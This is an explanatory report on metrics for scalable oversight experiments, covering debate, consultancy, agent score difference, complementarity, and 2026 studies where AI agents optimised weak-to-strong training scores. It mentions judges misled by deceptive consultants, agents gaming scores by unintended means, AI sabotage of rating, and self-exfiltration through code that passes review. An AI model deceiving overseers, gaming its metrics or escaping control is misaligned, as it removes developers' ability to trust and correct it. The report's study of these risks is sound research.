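Kenton and colleagues show the judges' accuracies as bar charts without printing the values, so readers cannot compute R exactly, even for the extractive tasks. The order of the bars still gives a range for R. GPT-3.5 and the two Gemini judges scored higher with debate than alone but lower than with the article, so R was between 0 and 1. For Gemma 7B, R was about 0 or lower. The QuALITY questions came from the set of 400 on which Khan and colleagues had found that debate recovered about 60% of the gap.

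Even these three ceilings differ. A QuALITY story is long, and the judge can't know its plot in advance. A BoolQ article is short and covers facts that a language model may already know, so the floor may be high and the gap small. On GPQA, the "article" is a specialist's explanation of the correct answer, so a judge who reads it has something close to the answer key.

The other six tasks have no article, so a researcher calculating R has to use the stronger model's score or a perfect score as the ceiling. Suppose a weak judge improves from 70% to 77% on the closed tasks. R is 7/14 = 0.50 if the ceiling is Gemini 1.5 Pro's 84%, and 7/30 = 0.23 if it is a perfect score. The first value measures progress towards the accuracy of the supervised model, and the second is the fraction by which the judge's error rate fell. Neither is comparable with R from an extractive task, which measures how well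 a debate replaces reading the article.

A strong-model ceiling doesn't work when the judge is as capable as the debaters. When Gemini 1.5 Pro is the judge on the closed and multimodal tasks, the floor and the ceiling are the same score, so R is undefined.

R can also be high when a judge trusts the consultant blindly. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the closed questions. A judge that always agreed would also score 84%, for an R of 1, without ever catching a mistake. The real judges came close to this, since they were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued back, the judges did slightly worse if the first debater had chosen correctly and much better if it had chosen wrongly. R combines these two effects in one number, and the result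 depends mostly on how often the strong model is right.

A perfect score is a realistic ceiling on only some tasks. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that their best judge got wrong. On PrOntoQA, 11 of the 12 errors were logical mistakes that a better judge could have avoided, often made after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. On TruthfulQA, 6 of the 12 errors involved ambiguous questions, and one could not be settled without outside information, so even very good assistance will not close all of the gap to a perfect score on TruthfulQA.

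Written explanations could supply an informed-judge ceiling for more tasks. The two versions of GPQA use the same source questions, so a judge's score with the explanation could serve as the ceiling for the version without it. Kenton and colleagues also restricted MMMU to questions that come with an explanation, so that someone could later build a version that includes the explanations.

The critic's score in a debate is another possible ceiling, because a judge that simply copied the critic would match it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, played by the same model, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. In two of five pairings of models, the critic was no better than the judge, within the margin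 of error, so there was almost no gap to close, and debate had no significant effect. In the other three, the critic was clearly better, and debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points with the main prompts.

The solving model's own success rate would be the wrong ceiling here. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the logic puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, but these rates don't measure how well either model checks a solution.

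Elasky and colleagues also scored judges by macro-F1 rather than accuracy. Macro-F1 scores a judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. Their strongest open model solved 73.7% of the programming problems, so a judge that approved all its answers would be about 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.42 (computed here). A fraction based on macro-F1 is therefore not comparable with one based on accuracy, even for the same judge and solutions.

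### Mean, median and pooled fractions

Suppose that a researcher has found a suitable ceiling for each of three tasks and wants one number for all of them.

| Task | F | A | C | Gain | Gap | R | R with a perfect score as ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 80 | 84 | 85 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 60 | 58 | 62 | −2 | 2 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| Mean | | | | | | 0.10 | 0.18 |
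| Median | | | | | | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pooled | | | | 22 | 47 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The mean of 0.10 is the fraction to expect on a task picked at random from the three. Each task counts equally, so a loss of 2 points on task 3 nearly cancels gains of 20 and 4 points on the other two. If the assisted score on task 3 had been 60 instead of 58, a difference of fewer than three questions on a test of 128, the mean would have been 0.43.

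The median of 0.50 is the value of R on the middle task. It would be the same if R on task 3 were −10, so it can hide harm on individual tasks.

The pooled fraction of 0.47 is the share of all the available points that the assistance recovered. Task 1 dominates it because that task accounts for 85% of the total gap. Without task 1, the pooled fraction would fall to 2/7 = 0.29. The pooled fraction is the right summary if a point of accuracy is worth the same on every task and the mix of tasks resembles the intended use.

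A geometric mean is not available, because one of the fractions is negative.

Replacing the three ceilings with a perfect score changes the averages and also moves the highest fraction from task 2 to task 1. An average over the nine tasks in the 2024 study would mix informed-judge ceilings with strong-model or perfect ones, so it would partly depend on how many tasks of each kind the researchers happened to include.

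Researchers who train AI systems to play Atari games have used this kind of average for longer. They usually rescale each game's score so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1, which is R with a random floor and a human ceiling. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, warn that a few outlying games can dominate the mean, and that scores of zero on nearly half the games would leave the median unchanged. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, with an interval for its uncertainty. With one result for each of nine tasks, that would mean dropping about two at each end. They also suggest plotting the share of results above each possible score, which would make a −1.00 visible.

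Physics teachers face a similar choice when they measure how much a class has learned. They divide the gain between tests before and after the course by the largest gain possible, which is R with a perfect score as the ceiling. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) distinguishes the "gain of averages", based on the class's average scores, from the "average of gains", based on each student's own fraction. The first corresponds to the pooled fraction and the second to the mean. The two are usually close in large classes but can differ considerably in small ones. A student with a perfect first score has no gap, so the average of gains needs a special rule for that student.

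### The scale of measurement

In all these fractions, a rise from 50% to 70% counts the same as a rise from 70% to 90%. That is reasonable if every additional correct answer is worth the same. But the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 2.3 in the first rise (from 1:1 to 7:3) and by a factor of 3.9 in the second (from 7:3 to 9:1).

The log-odds scale turns equal factors into equal distances. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 0 for 50%, 0.85 for 70% and 2.20 for 90%. On task 1, R is then

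R = (0.85 − 0) / (2.20 − 0) = 0.39

The judge closed half of the gap in accuracy but only 39% of the gap in log-odds. The fractions for tasks 2 and 3 hardly change, at 0.78 and −0.98, because the conversion to log-odds is nearly linear over such small ranges of accuracy. The pooled fraction falls from 0.47 to 0.39, and the mean from 0.10 to 0.06.

Converting to log-odds can also reverse which of two tasks has the higher R. On a fourth task with scores of 50, 59 and 70, R is lower than on task 1 when measured in accuracy (0.45) but higher than on task 1 when both are measured in log-odds (0.43 on the fourth task). Two kinds of assistance on the same task always keep their order, since higher accuracy also means higher log-odds.

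Psychologists know this problem from experiments on memory. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example in which two changes have equal effects on the strength of a memory but unequal effects on the probability of recalling it, because that probability does not rise linearly with strength. To estimate how much a judge's underlying ability improved, one has to assume a similar relationship between ability and accuracy, and one cannot tell from the accuracies alone which assumption is right. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* adds that some differences between effects disappear on another scale.

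A perfect score cannot be the ceiling when the gap is measured in log-odds. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so any assisted score below 100% would count as closing none of the gap.

### Raw gains and reduction in error

Reporting raw gains, as Carro and colleagues do, avoids having to choose a ceiling for each task. The results for their judges also depend heavily on the measure used. All the values below except the accuracies were calculated for this report.

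| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Raw gain | Reduction in error | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 points | 28% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 5.6 points | 37% | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | −6.3 points | −43% | −0.43 |

People gained nearly three times as many points as GPT-5.2 and also gained more in log-odds, but GPT-5.2 eliminated a larger share of its errors. Each judge's result has the same sign in every column, so the choice of measure affects how much debate appears to have helped, but not whether it helped.

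Raw gains are the easiest to interpret, but they favour judges and tasks with low floors, because a judge that starts at 85% cannot gain more than 15 points.

Reduction in error corrects for this by using a perfect score as the ceiling for every task, though a perfect score is not equally attainable on all of them. It may also overcorrect. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) compared measures of learning for 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. They concluded that the physics teachers' fraction is biased in favour of groups with high scores on the first test. Earlier studies had disagreed about the direction of the bias, so the direction may depend on the test and the students.

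Nissen and colleagues compare the fraction with Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the spread of scores among students. Cohen's d needs no ceiling, but it works poorly in experiments with model judges, because a handful of models is too few to estimate a spread, and the spread across individual right-or-wrong answers depends only on the accuracy.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Their example is a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI agent chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to argue for on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore give a weak judge high accuracy, and an R of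 1 if the agent's score is used as the ceiling, even though the judge does no oversight.

Their alternative, the agent score difference (ASD), measures how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. It requires two separate runs on each question. In the first, the agent argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability p₁. In the second, the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability p₂. Then

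ASD = log p₁ − log p₂

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The two probabilities need not sum to 1, because they come from different conversations. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is 0 and the agent has no incentive to tell the truth.

When identical debaters speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the ASD is the log-odds the judge assigns to the true answer. The same is true when the judge answers alone, so unaided answering can serve as a baseline.

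The logarithm is infinite when a probability is 0, so in practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors. Their formula simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₂), which ranges from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the agents.

| Protocol | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
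| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The judge did far worse with consultancy than with no assistance. A single argument without questions did not have this effect, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate.

The ASD doesn't require choosing a ceiling, but it also doesn't account for how much the judge already knew. The judge alone already had most of the score it reached with debate. It gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.81, and the two simultaneous versions of debate raised this to 0.85 and 0.86. With the maximum ASD of 2 as the ceiling, those versions closed 19% and 25% of the gap (all computed here). An ASD of 1.4 on an easy task could therefore reflect less help than an ASD of 0.7 on a hard one.

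ASD does not show how accurate the judge would be in use either, because that also depends on how often agents argue for false answers. ASD also depends on the scoring rule. With logarithms, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 give the same ASD as 0.8 and 0.6. With squared errors, the first pair gives 0.2 and the second gives 0.4 (computed here).

The two runs rely on current models following instructions to argue honestly or dishonestly. A model prompted to lie may be less convincing than one that has learned to deceive, in which case the measured ASD would be too high. The published values are also averages over questions, so a protocol could have a high ASD and still reward lying on a few of them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose that future work look at the worst values, because a single piece of vulnerable code that passes review could be enough for an AI system to copy itself out of its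 developer's control.

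## Two 2025 studies with human judges: improving raters and strong assistants

Human judges improve with practice, whereas a model judge stays the same until someone retrains it. A floor measured early in a project with human judges may therefore be too low by the end. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues observed this in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, which they reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, first published in October 2025.

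The design is a form of sandwiching. In an early talk about the project, *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) explained that the raters were worse at checking facts than the AI assistant, which was worse than expert fact-checkers. The aim was for raters working with the AI to match the experts.

### Fact-checking with different kinds of help

The raters judged whether 1,918 individual sentences were accurate, all taken from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters could search the web even without AI help, so the floor is not a fully unaided score.

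Three specially trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the correct label. A single fact-checker would sometimes disagree with the majority, so an expert ceiling on accuracy would be somewhat below 100%.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unassisted raters in the first wave of the study.

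Jain and colleagues then divided the sentences between AI and people, keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using people's judgments for the remaining 280. The AI was right on only about 60% of those 280, fewer than the raters. When a majority vote of unassisted raters decided them, the combined system was right 89.3% of the time, significantly better than the AI alone (p = .012). The researchers chose the threshold on the same data, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high.

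In the second wave, they tested whether people did better on the 280 difficult sentences with help. They compared an unassisted group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's output. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one group.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | R, perfect score as ceiling (computed here) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | |
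| Search results | 68.7% | 0.04 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 0.18 |
| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | −0.07 |

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy (p = .023). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were 84% to 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. With quotations alone, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong.

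### What a moving floor does to the fraction

For the third wave, the researchers went back to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to experience, though changes in who took part could explain some of it.

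The quotations no longer gave a significant benefit (p = .647 compared with unassisted raters, for majority votes on sentences where the AI's confidence was at most 0.70). Showing raters everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004).

To see how a rising floor affects R, suppose expert fact-checkers would score 95% on the full set and assisted raters score 85%. Both numbers are hypothetical, but Jain and colleagues measured the floors.

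| Floor | Gain | Gap | R (computed here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, 75.1% | 9.9 | 19.9 | 0.50 |
| Third wave, 82.7% | 2.3 | 12.3 | 0.19 |

The same assisted score gives a much smaller fraction with the later floor. If the raters reached 85% during the third wave, 0.19 is the right value, because they would have scored 82.7% without help. Using 0.50 would attribute to the assistance 7.6 points that the raters gained through practice.

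The error has a simple form. Let λ be the share of the original gap that the raters closed by themselves, here 7.6 / 19.9 = 0.38. Then

R(old floor) = λ + (1 − λ) × R(current floor)

Help that achieved nothing would still appear to close 38% of the gap.

Practice can also raise R. If it adds the same number of points with and without help, the gain from help stays the same while the gap shrinks. A constant gain of 6 points would give an R of 0.30 with the first floor and 0.49 with the second (computed here). At DeepMind the gain disappeared, probably because experienced raters could find for themselves the information the quotations had provided.

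One of the study's main results compares assisted raters with an unassisted baseline from an earlier wave. After the second wave, the researchers collected more ratings with quotations and opened the task to everyone who had taken part before. The combined system, which used a majority vote of these raters on the difficult sentences, scored 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the first-wave system with unassisted raters (p = .001). In the third wave, when both groups worked at the same time, the scores were 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without.

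In the combined system, people judged only the 280 sentences, so even perfect human ratings would have given a score of about 93.5%. With that ceiling, quotations closed 48% of the gap measured from the old floor and 6% in the third wave (all computed here). The second wave had its own unassisted group, so the quotations probably helped less experienced raters. But the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% reflects both that help and practice, as Jain and colleagues partly acknowledge.

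A concurrent control group fixes this problem. The researchers draw both groups at random from the same pool and have them work during the same period, so that practice, changes in recruitment and the time of day affect both groups' scores. Any difference between the groups is then due to either the help or chance.

A concurrent control group does not remove the effect of what people learned from earlier help. Participants in the third wave could join several experiments, so some unassisted raters may have picked up search habits from using the assistant earlier. The control score would then include a lasting benefit of the assistance, and R would be too low. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls on researchers to build such learning into their experiments and test it.

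Another way to keep the floor current is to ask judges for their answer just before they get help, as Carro and colleagues did. This doesn't show how well the judges could have done alone with the same extra time, which can matter a lot.

### Judges with a more accurate assistant

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, July 2025) reports two studies in which the assistant was already more accurate than the people it helped. Both used two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the assistant was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were right 75% of the time.

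In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They first answered alone, then talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. The setup for the others was close to open consultancy.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% but remained significantly below the model's own 75% (p = .007). People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The arguments seemed to help on questions that the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

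People in the second study had more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could investigate to check its answer.

The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74% (p = 0.19). Both groups had become more confident in the AI's answer by the end of their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

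So neither the opposing arguments nor the list of questions beat open consultancy overall. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which another protocol had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. Elasky and colleagues later found an advantage for debate, but with model judges. Recchia's results do not rule out better protocols, because both interventions were simple and experts thought that only about 40% of the questions on GPT-4's lists would help a non-expert.

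A small extra group of ten people did the second study's task using only web search. They scored 73%, about the same as everyone else. This changes the meaning of the result completely:

- With chance as the floor and the model's 75% as the ceiling, R is 0.96 for open consultancy and 0.92 with the added list (both computed here).
- With the web-search group as the floor, the gap is only 2 points. R is 0.5 for open consultancy and 0 with the list (both computed here).

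The first pair of values overstates the AI's effect, because participants also spent 20 minutes researching each question, and the group without AI did equally well with research alone. The difference in the second pair is little more than noise. Scores in the web-search group varied so much that its average has a standard error of almost 4 points (computed here), twice the gap. Two of its members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study.

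### R for a judge who copies the assistant

If M is the assistant's accuracy, a judge who always accepts the assistant's answers has

R(copying) = (M − F) / (C − F)

Subtracting this from the R of the actual judges gives

R − R(copying) = (A − M) / (C − F)

In the first of Recchia's studies, F was 55%, A was 71% and M was 75%. If experts would score 90%, the assisted participants closed 16/35, or 46%, of the gap to the experts. Copying the model's answers would have closed more of the gap, 20/35 or 57% (both shares are computed here).

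A fraction of 0.46 does not show this. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that previous studies had found AI explanations made human-AI teams more accurate, but only where the AI alone was better than the team.

### Complementarity

Research on human-AI teams often uses a stricter test, called complementarity or synergy, which requires the team to be more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, treat these as separate conditions and call being more accurate than the human alone "human augmentation". This is the same as R > 0 as long as the ceiling is above the floor. Complementarity also requires R to exceed R(copying).

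*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and, according to Recchia and colleagues' summary, found that human-AI teams were on average less accurate than the better of the two partners alone. Teams tended to beat both partners when the human was the stronger one, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was stronger.

The participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment passed the test, since they beat the model by about 10 points. Recchia and colleagues later analyzed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, people were less likely to be right when their conversation with the assistant went beyond one exchange. The participants may therefore have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, so the advantage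 should shrink as models improve.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model had low confidence.

| Experiment | Human alone | AI alone | Assisted human | R, perfect score as ceiling (computed here) | Beats both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 sandwiching, MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 0.43 | Yes |
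| Recchia, first study | 55% | 75% | 71% | 0.36 | No |
| Recchia, second study, open consultancy | 73% | 75% | 74% | 0.04 | No |
| Xu, low-confidence questions | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | 0.14 | By 0.6 points |

The first two experiments have similar values of R but opposite results on complementarity. R is much lower in Xu's experiment than in Recchia's first study, but only Xu's participants beat the AI.

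A team can also pass the test when the AI gives the human no help. In DeepMind's first wave, the combined system beat both the AI alone and the raters alone, even though the raters saw no AI output. All of the improvement came from choosing whether the AI or the raters should judge each sentence.

### The case for each measure

The main argument for requiring complementarity is that if assisted judges are less accurate than their assistant, a developer who wants accurate labels could use the assistant's answers and not pay the judges. Jain and colleagues add that there is little reason to keep people involved in most decisions if AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams. Requiring complementarity also keeps researchers from counting blind trust as successful oversight, since a judge who copies the assistant can only tie with it.

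The argument for R is that accuracy is not the only reason to have a human judge. Jain and colleagues warn that future AI systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process, in which case developers could not safely let a model decide. A model's accuracy on test questions is weak evidence of how it would answer if it were trying to deceive. If a person has to decide anyway, developers need to know how much the help improves that person's decisions, which R measures.

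Complementarity also becomes harder to achieve as the assistant improves, even if people benefit just as much. Suppose help raises judges from 60% to 75%. They achieve complementarity if the assistant scores 70% alone but not if it scores 80%, although R is the same in both cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that complementarity is possible only while the AI is strong enough to help the human but not yet strong enough to replace them.

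A much stronger AI can also discourage people from correcting it. Campagner and colleagues report this effect, which they call the "dominance trap", in their analysis of seven clinical cases. A falling rate of complementarity could therefore mean that people have less to add, or that they have stopped trying to correct the AI.

R is suited to comparing forms of help for a judge who will remain in charge, while complementarity is suited to deciding whether a judge improves on the AI's own answers. Readers can calculate both from studies that publish F, A, C and M.

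### Whether judges catch the assistant's errors

Neither measure shows how often people correct the AI, because each depends on a balance of good and bad changes. Relative to the AI alone, the team's score is

A − M = share of AI errors corrected − share of correct AI answers rejected

where both shares are of all questions. In Recchia's first study, the model was wrong on one of each participant's four questions, or 192 of 768 in total. Participants answered 72 of these correctly, which is 9.4% of all questions. They must have rejected a correct answer on about 13.4%, which explains why they finished 4 points behind the model (computed here). Not all 72 successes were due to the participants' own judgment, since in 20 cases the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation.

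A team can even pass the complementarity test by copying the model more. Xu's participants beat GPT-5-mini by less than one question in a set of 122 (computed here), and they gained mostly by adopting its correct suggestions. Help improved their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a stronger version of this with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, many of them about deception or unsafe behaviour by AI. In one condition, Gemini divided each task into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The majority of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it, slightly better than Gemini alone at about 63.4% (computed here). However, on the questions that Gemini got wrong, assisted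 raters were right only 21.8% of the time, compared with 36.2% for unassisted raters. The share of all questions that raters got right and Gemini got wrong therefore fell from about 13% to 8% with assistance (computed here).

The researchers warn that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the difference. On some questions, the Gemini that answered alone could search the web, while the one helping raters could not. But a similar pattern appeared when Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers. Accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

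Such a loss matters most when the AI misses a danger. For some questions, raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unassisted raters were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% for raters with Gemini's smaller tasks. Both kinds of help did improve accuracy on safe plans.

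## Automated researchers in 2026: the fraction as a target to maximize

In the studies described so far, researchers chose a form of help or a training method and then measured the fraction of the gap it closed. In two studies from 2026, Anthropic had AI agents try to raise that fraction. The agents proposed training methods, tested them, saw the resulting fraction and tried again. A fraction found this way needs more checking than one that researchers calculated once at the end.

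### The April search for weak-to-strong methods

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem that Burns and colleagues posed, of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. In 2023, ordinary training on this kind of task gave a PGR of only about 10%.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. They started with the researchers' code and had a shared forum for results and a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, so the agents also spent about seven times as long (computed here).

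Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Their best PGR without the suggestions was a little under 0.7, almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

Several of the agents' methods used the strong model's judgment to correct the weak labels. In one method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, the strong model compared each pair of replies before any fine-tuning, under several prompts and in both orders. The method then estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on different kinds of examples, combined these estimates with the strong model's comparisons to get a probability for each label, and trained the student on those probabilities.

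### What a PGR of 0.97 supports

On the chat test, a student trained on faulty labels did almost as well as the same model trained on correct ones. Wen and colleagues report PGRs without the accuracies behind them, so we don't know how accurate either was. The table shows what the two results would mean if the supervisor scored 60%. All the values are hypothetical and computed here.

| Ceiling | Student with PGR 0.23 | Student with PGR 0.97 | Difference |
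|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62.3% | 69.7% | 7.4 points |
| 80% | 64.6% | 79.4% | 14.8 points |
| 90% | 66.9% | 89.1% | 22.2 points |

The researchers chose the two models partly because they differed substantially in performance, so the gap was probably not tiny, and a wide gap makes PGR steadier. They also wanted a supervisor that did better than guessing and models small enough to train in under two hours.

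Choosing a pair this way also limits what the result covers. The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has eight times as many parameters as the supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and belongs to a later generation of models. It may already have had much of the knowledge the task required. The same method could produce a much lower PGR with a student that had less of that knowledge.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 models trained with different random seeds. Combining predictions usually helps models trained on correct labels too. If the ceiling came from a single training run, part of the 0.93 would come from combining predictions rather than from better use of weak labels.

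The way the agents received their scores probably also inflated the best result. The researchers removed the test labels from the agents' workspaces but let the agents request scores without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods. The highest-scoring method is likely to have benefited from luck on those particular questions.

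Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.60, and luck moves each method's accuracy by about one point, independently of the others. The best of the 100 would have an expected measured PGR of 0.73 if the gap were 20 points, and 0.85 if it were 10 points (both computed here). Luck of this size could explain part of a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but not all of it.

In both Anthropic studies, agents sometimes raised their scores by unintended means, and the researchers excluded the cases they found.

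### New tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues recommend testing ideas from such searches on entirely new datasets. Testing on questions from another source is not enough. The chat test already included questions from two collections that supplied no training data. On the other tasks, methods that exploited patterns in a dataset still did well on such questions.

They therefore applied two of the best chat methods to two other tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and whether computer programs were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. These results are good evidence that the best method's success on the chat questions was not just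 luck, although they come from the same two models.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training infrastructure and data on which replies people found helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. No PGR is available for this trial.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says the results vanished in production. That goes somewhat too far, because the production trial does not seem to have used the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic calls the method it tested there its agents' most effective, but the full write-up identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. A gain within the noise could also be a small real improvement.

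The failures on coding and on Sonnet 4 had similar causes. The coding method relied on the strong model's predictions before fine-tuning, which were much weaker than on mathematics. With Sonnet 4, the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences poorly, since they tried only a forced choice between two letters, without letting the model reason first.

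### Ten alignment failures with a perfect score as the ceiling

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to remove unwanted behaviour from small open models. For each of ten kinds of behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU and was then scored on three to five benchmarks.

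For each benchmark, the score is the closed fraction:

closed fraction = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

This is R with the untrained model as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling. "Untrained" means before the agents' training; developers had already trained these models to follow instructions. The agents maximized the geometric mean of the closed fractions. The best methods that passed a check on general ability had the following results.

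| Alignment failure | Behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating known falsehoods under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
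| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should stay private | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The ranking does not show which failures are easiest to fix in general, because the benchmarks and models differ between failures. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the usable model with the most room to improve. They required its score on every benchmark to be above 0.05 and below 0.9, which guarantees a measured gap of at least 10 points. The benchmarks average about 200 test examples, enough to make a 10-point gap nearly five times its standard error. With 25 examples, the minimum they allowed, the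 gap is 1.7 times its standard error (both ratios computed here), which does not meet Franz's rule.

A perfect score may also be impossible on some benchmarks because some of their labels may be wrong. The researchers checked about 25 examples from each benchmark and accepted it only if the labels were right. If 11% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a check of that size would still find no error about one time in twenty (computed here).

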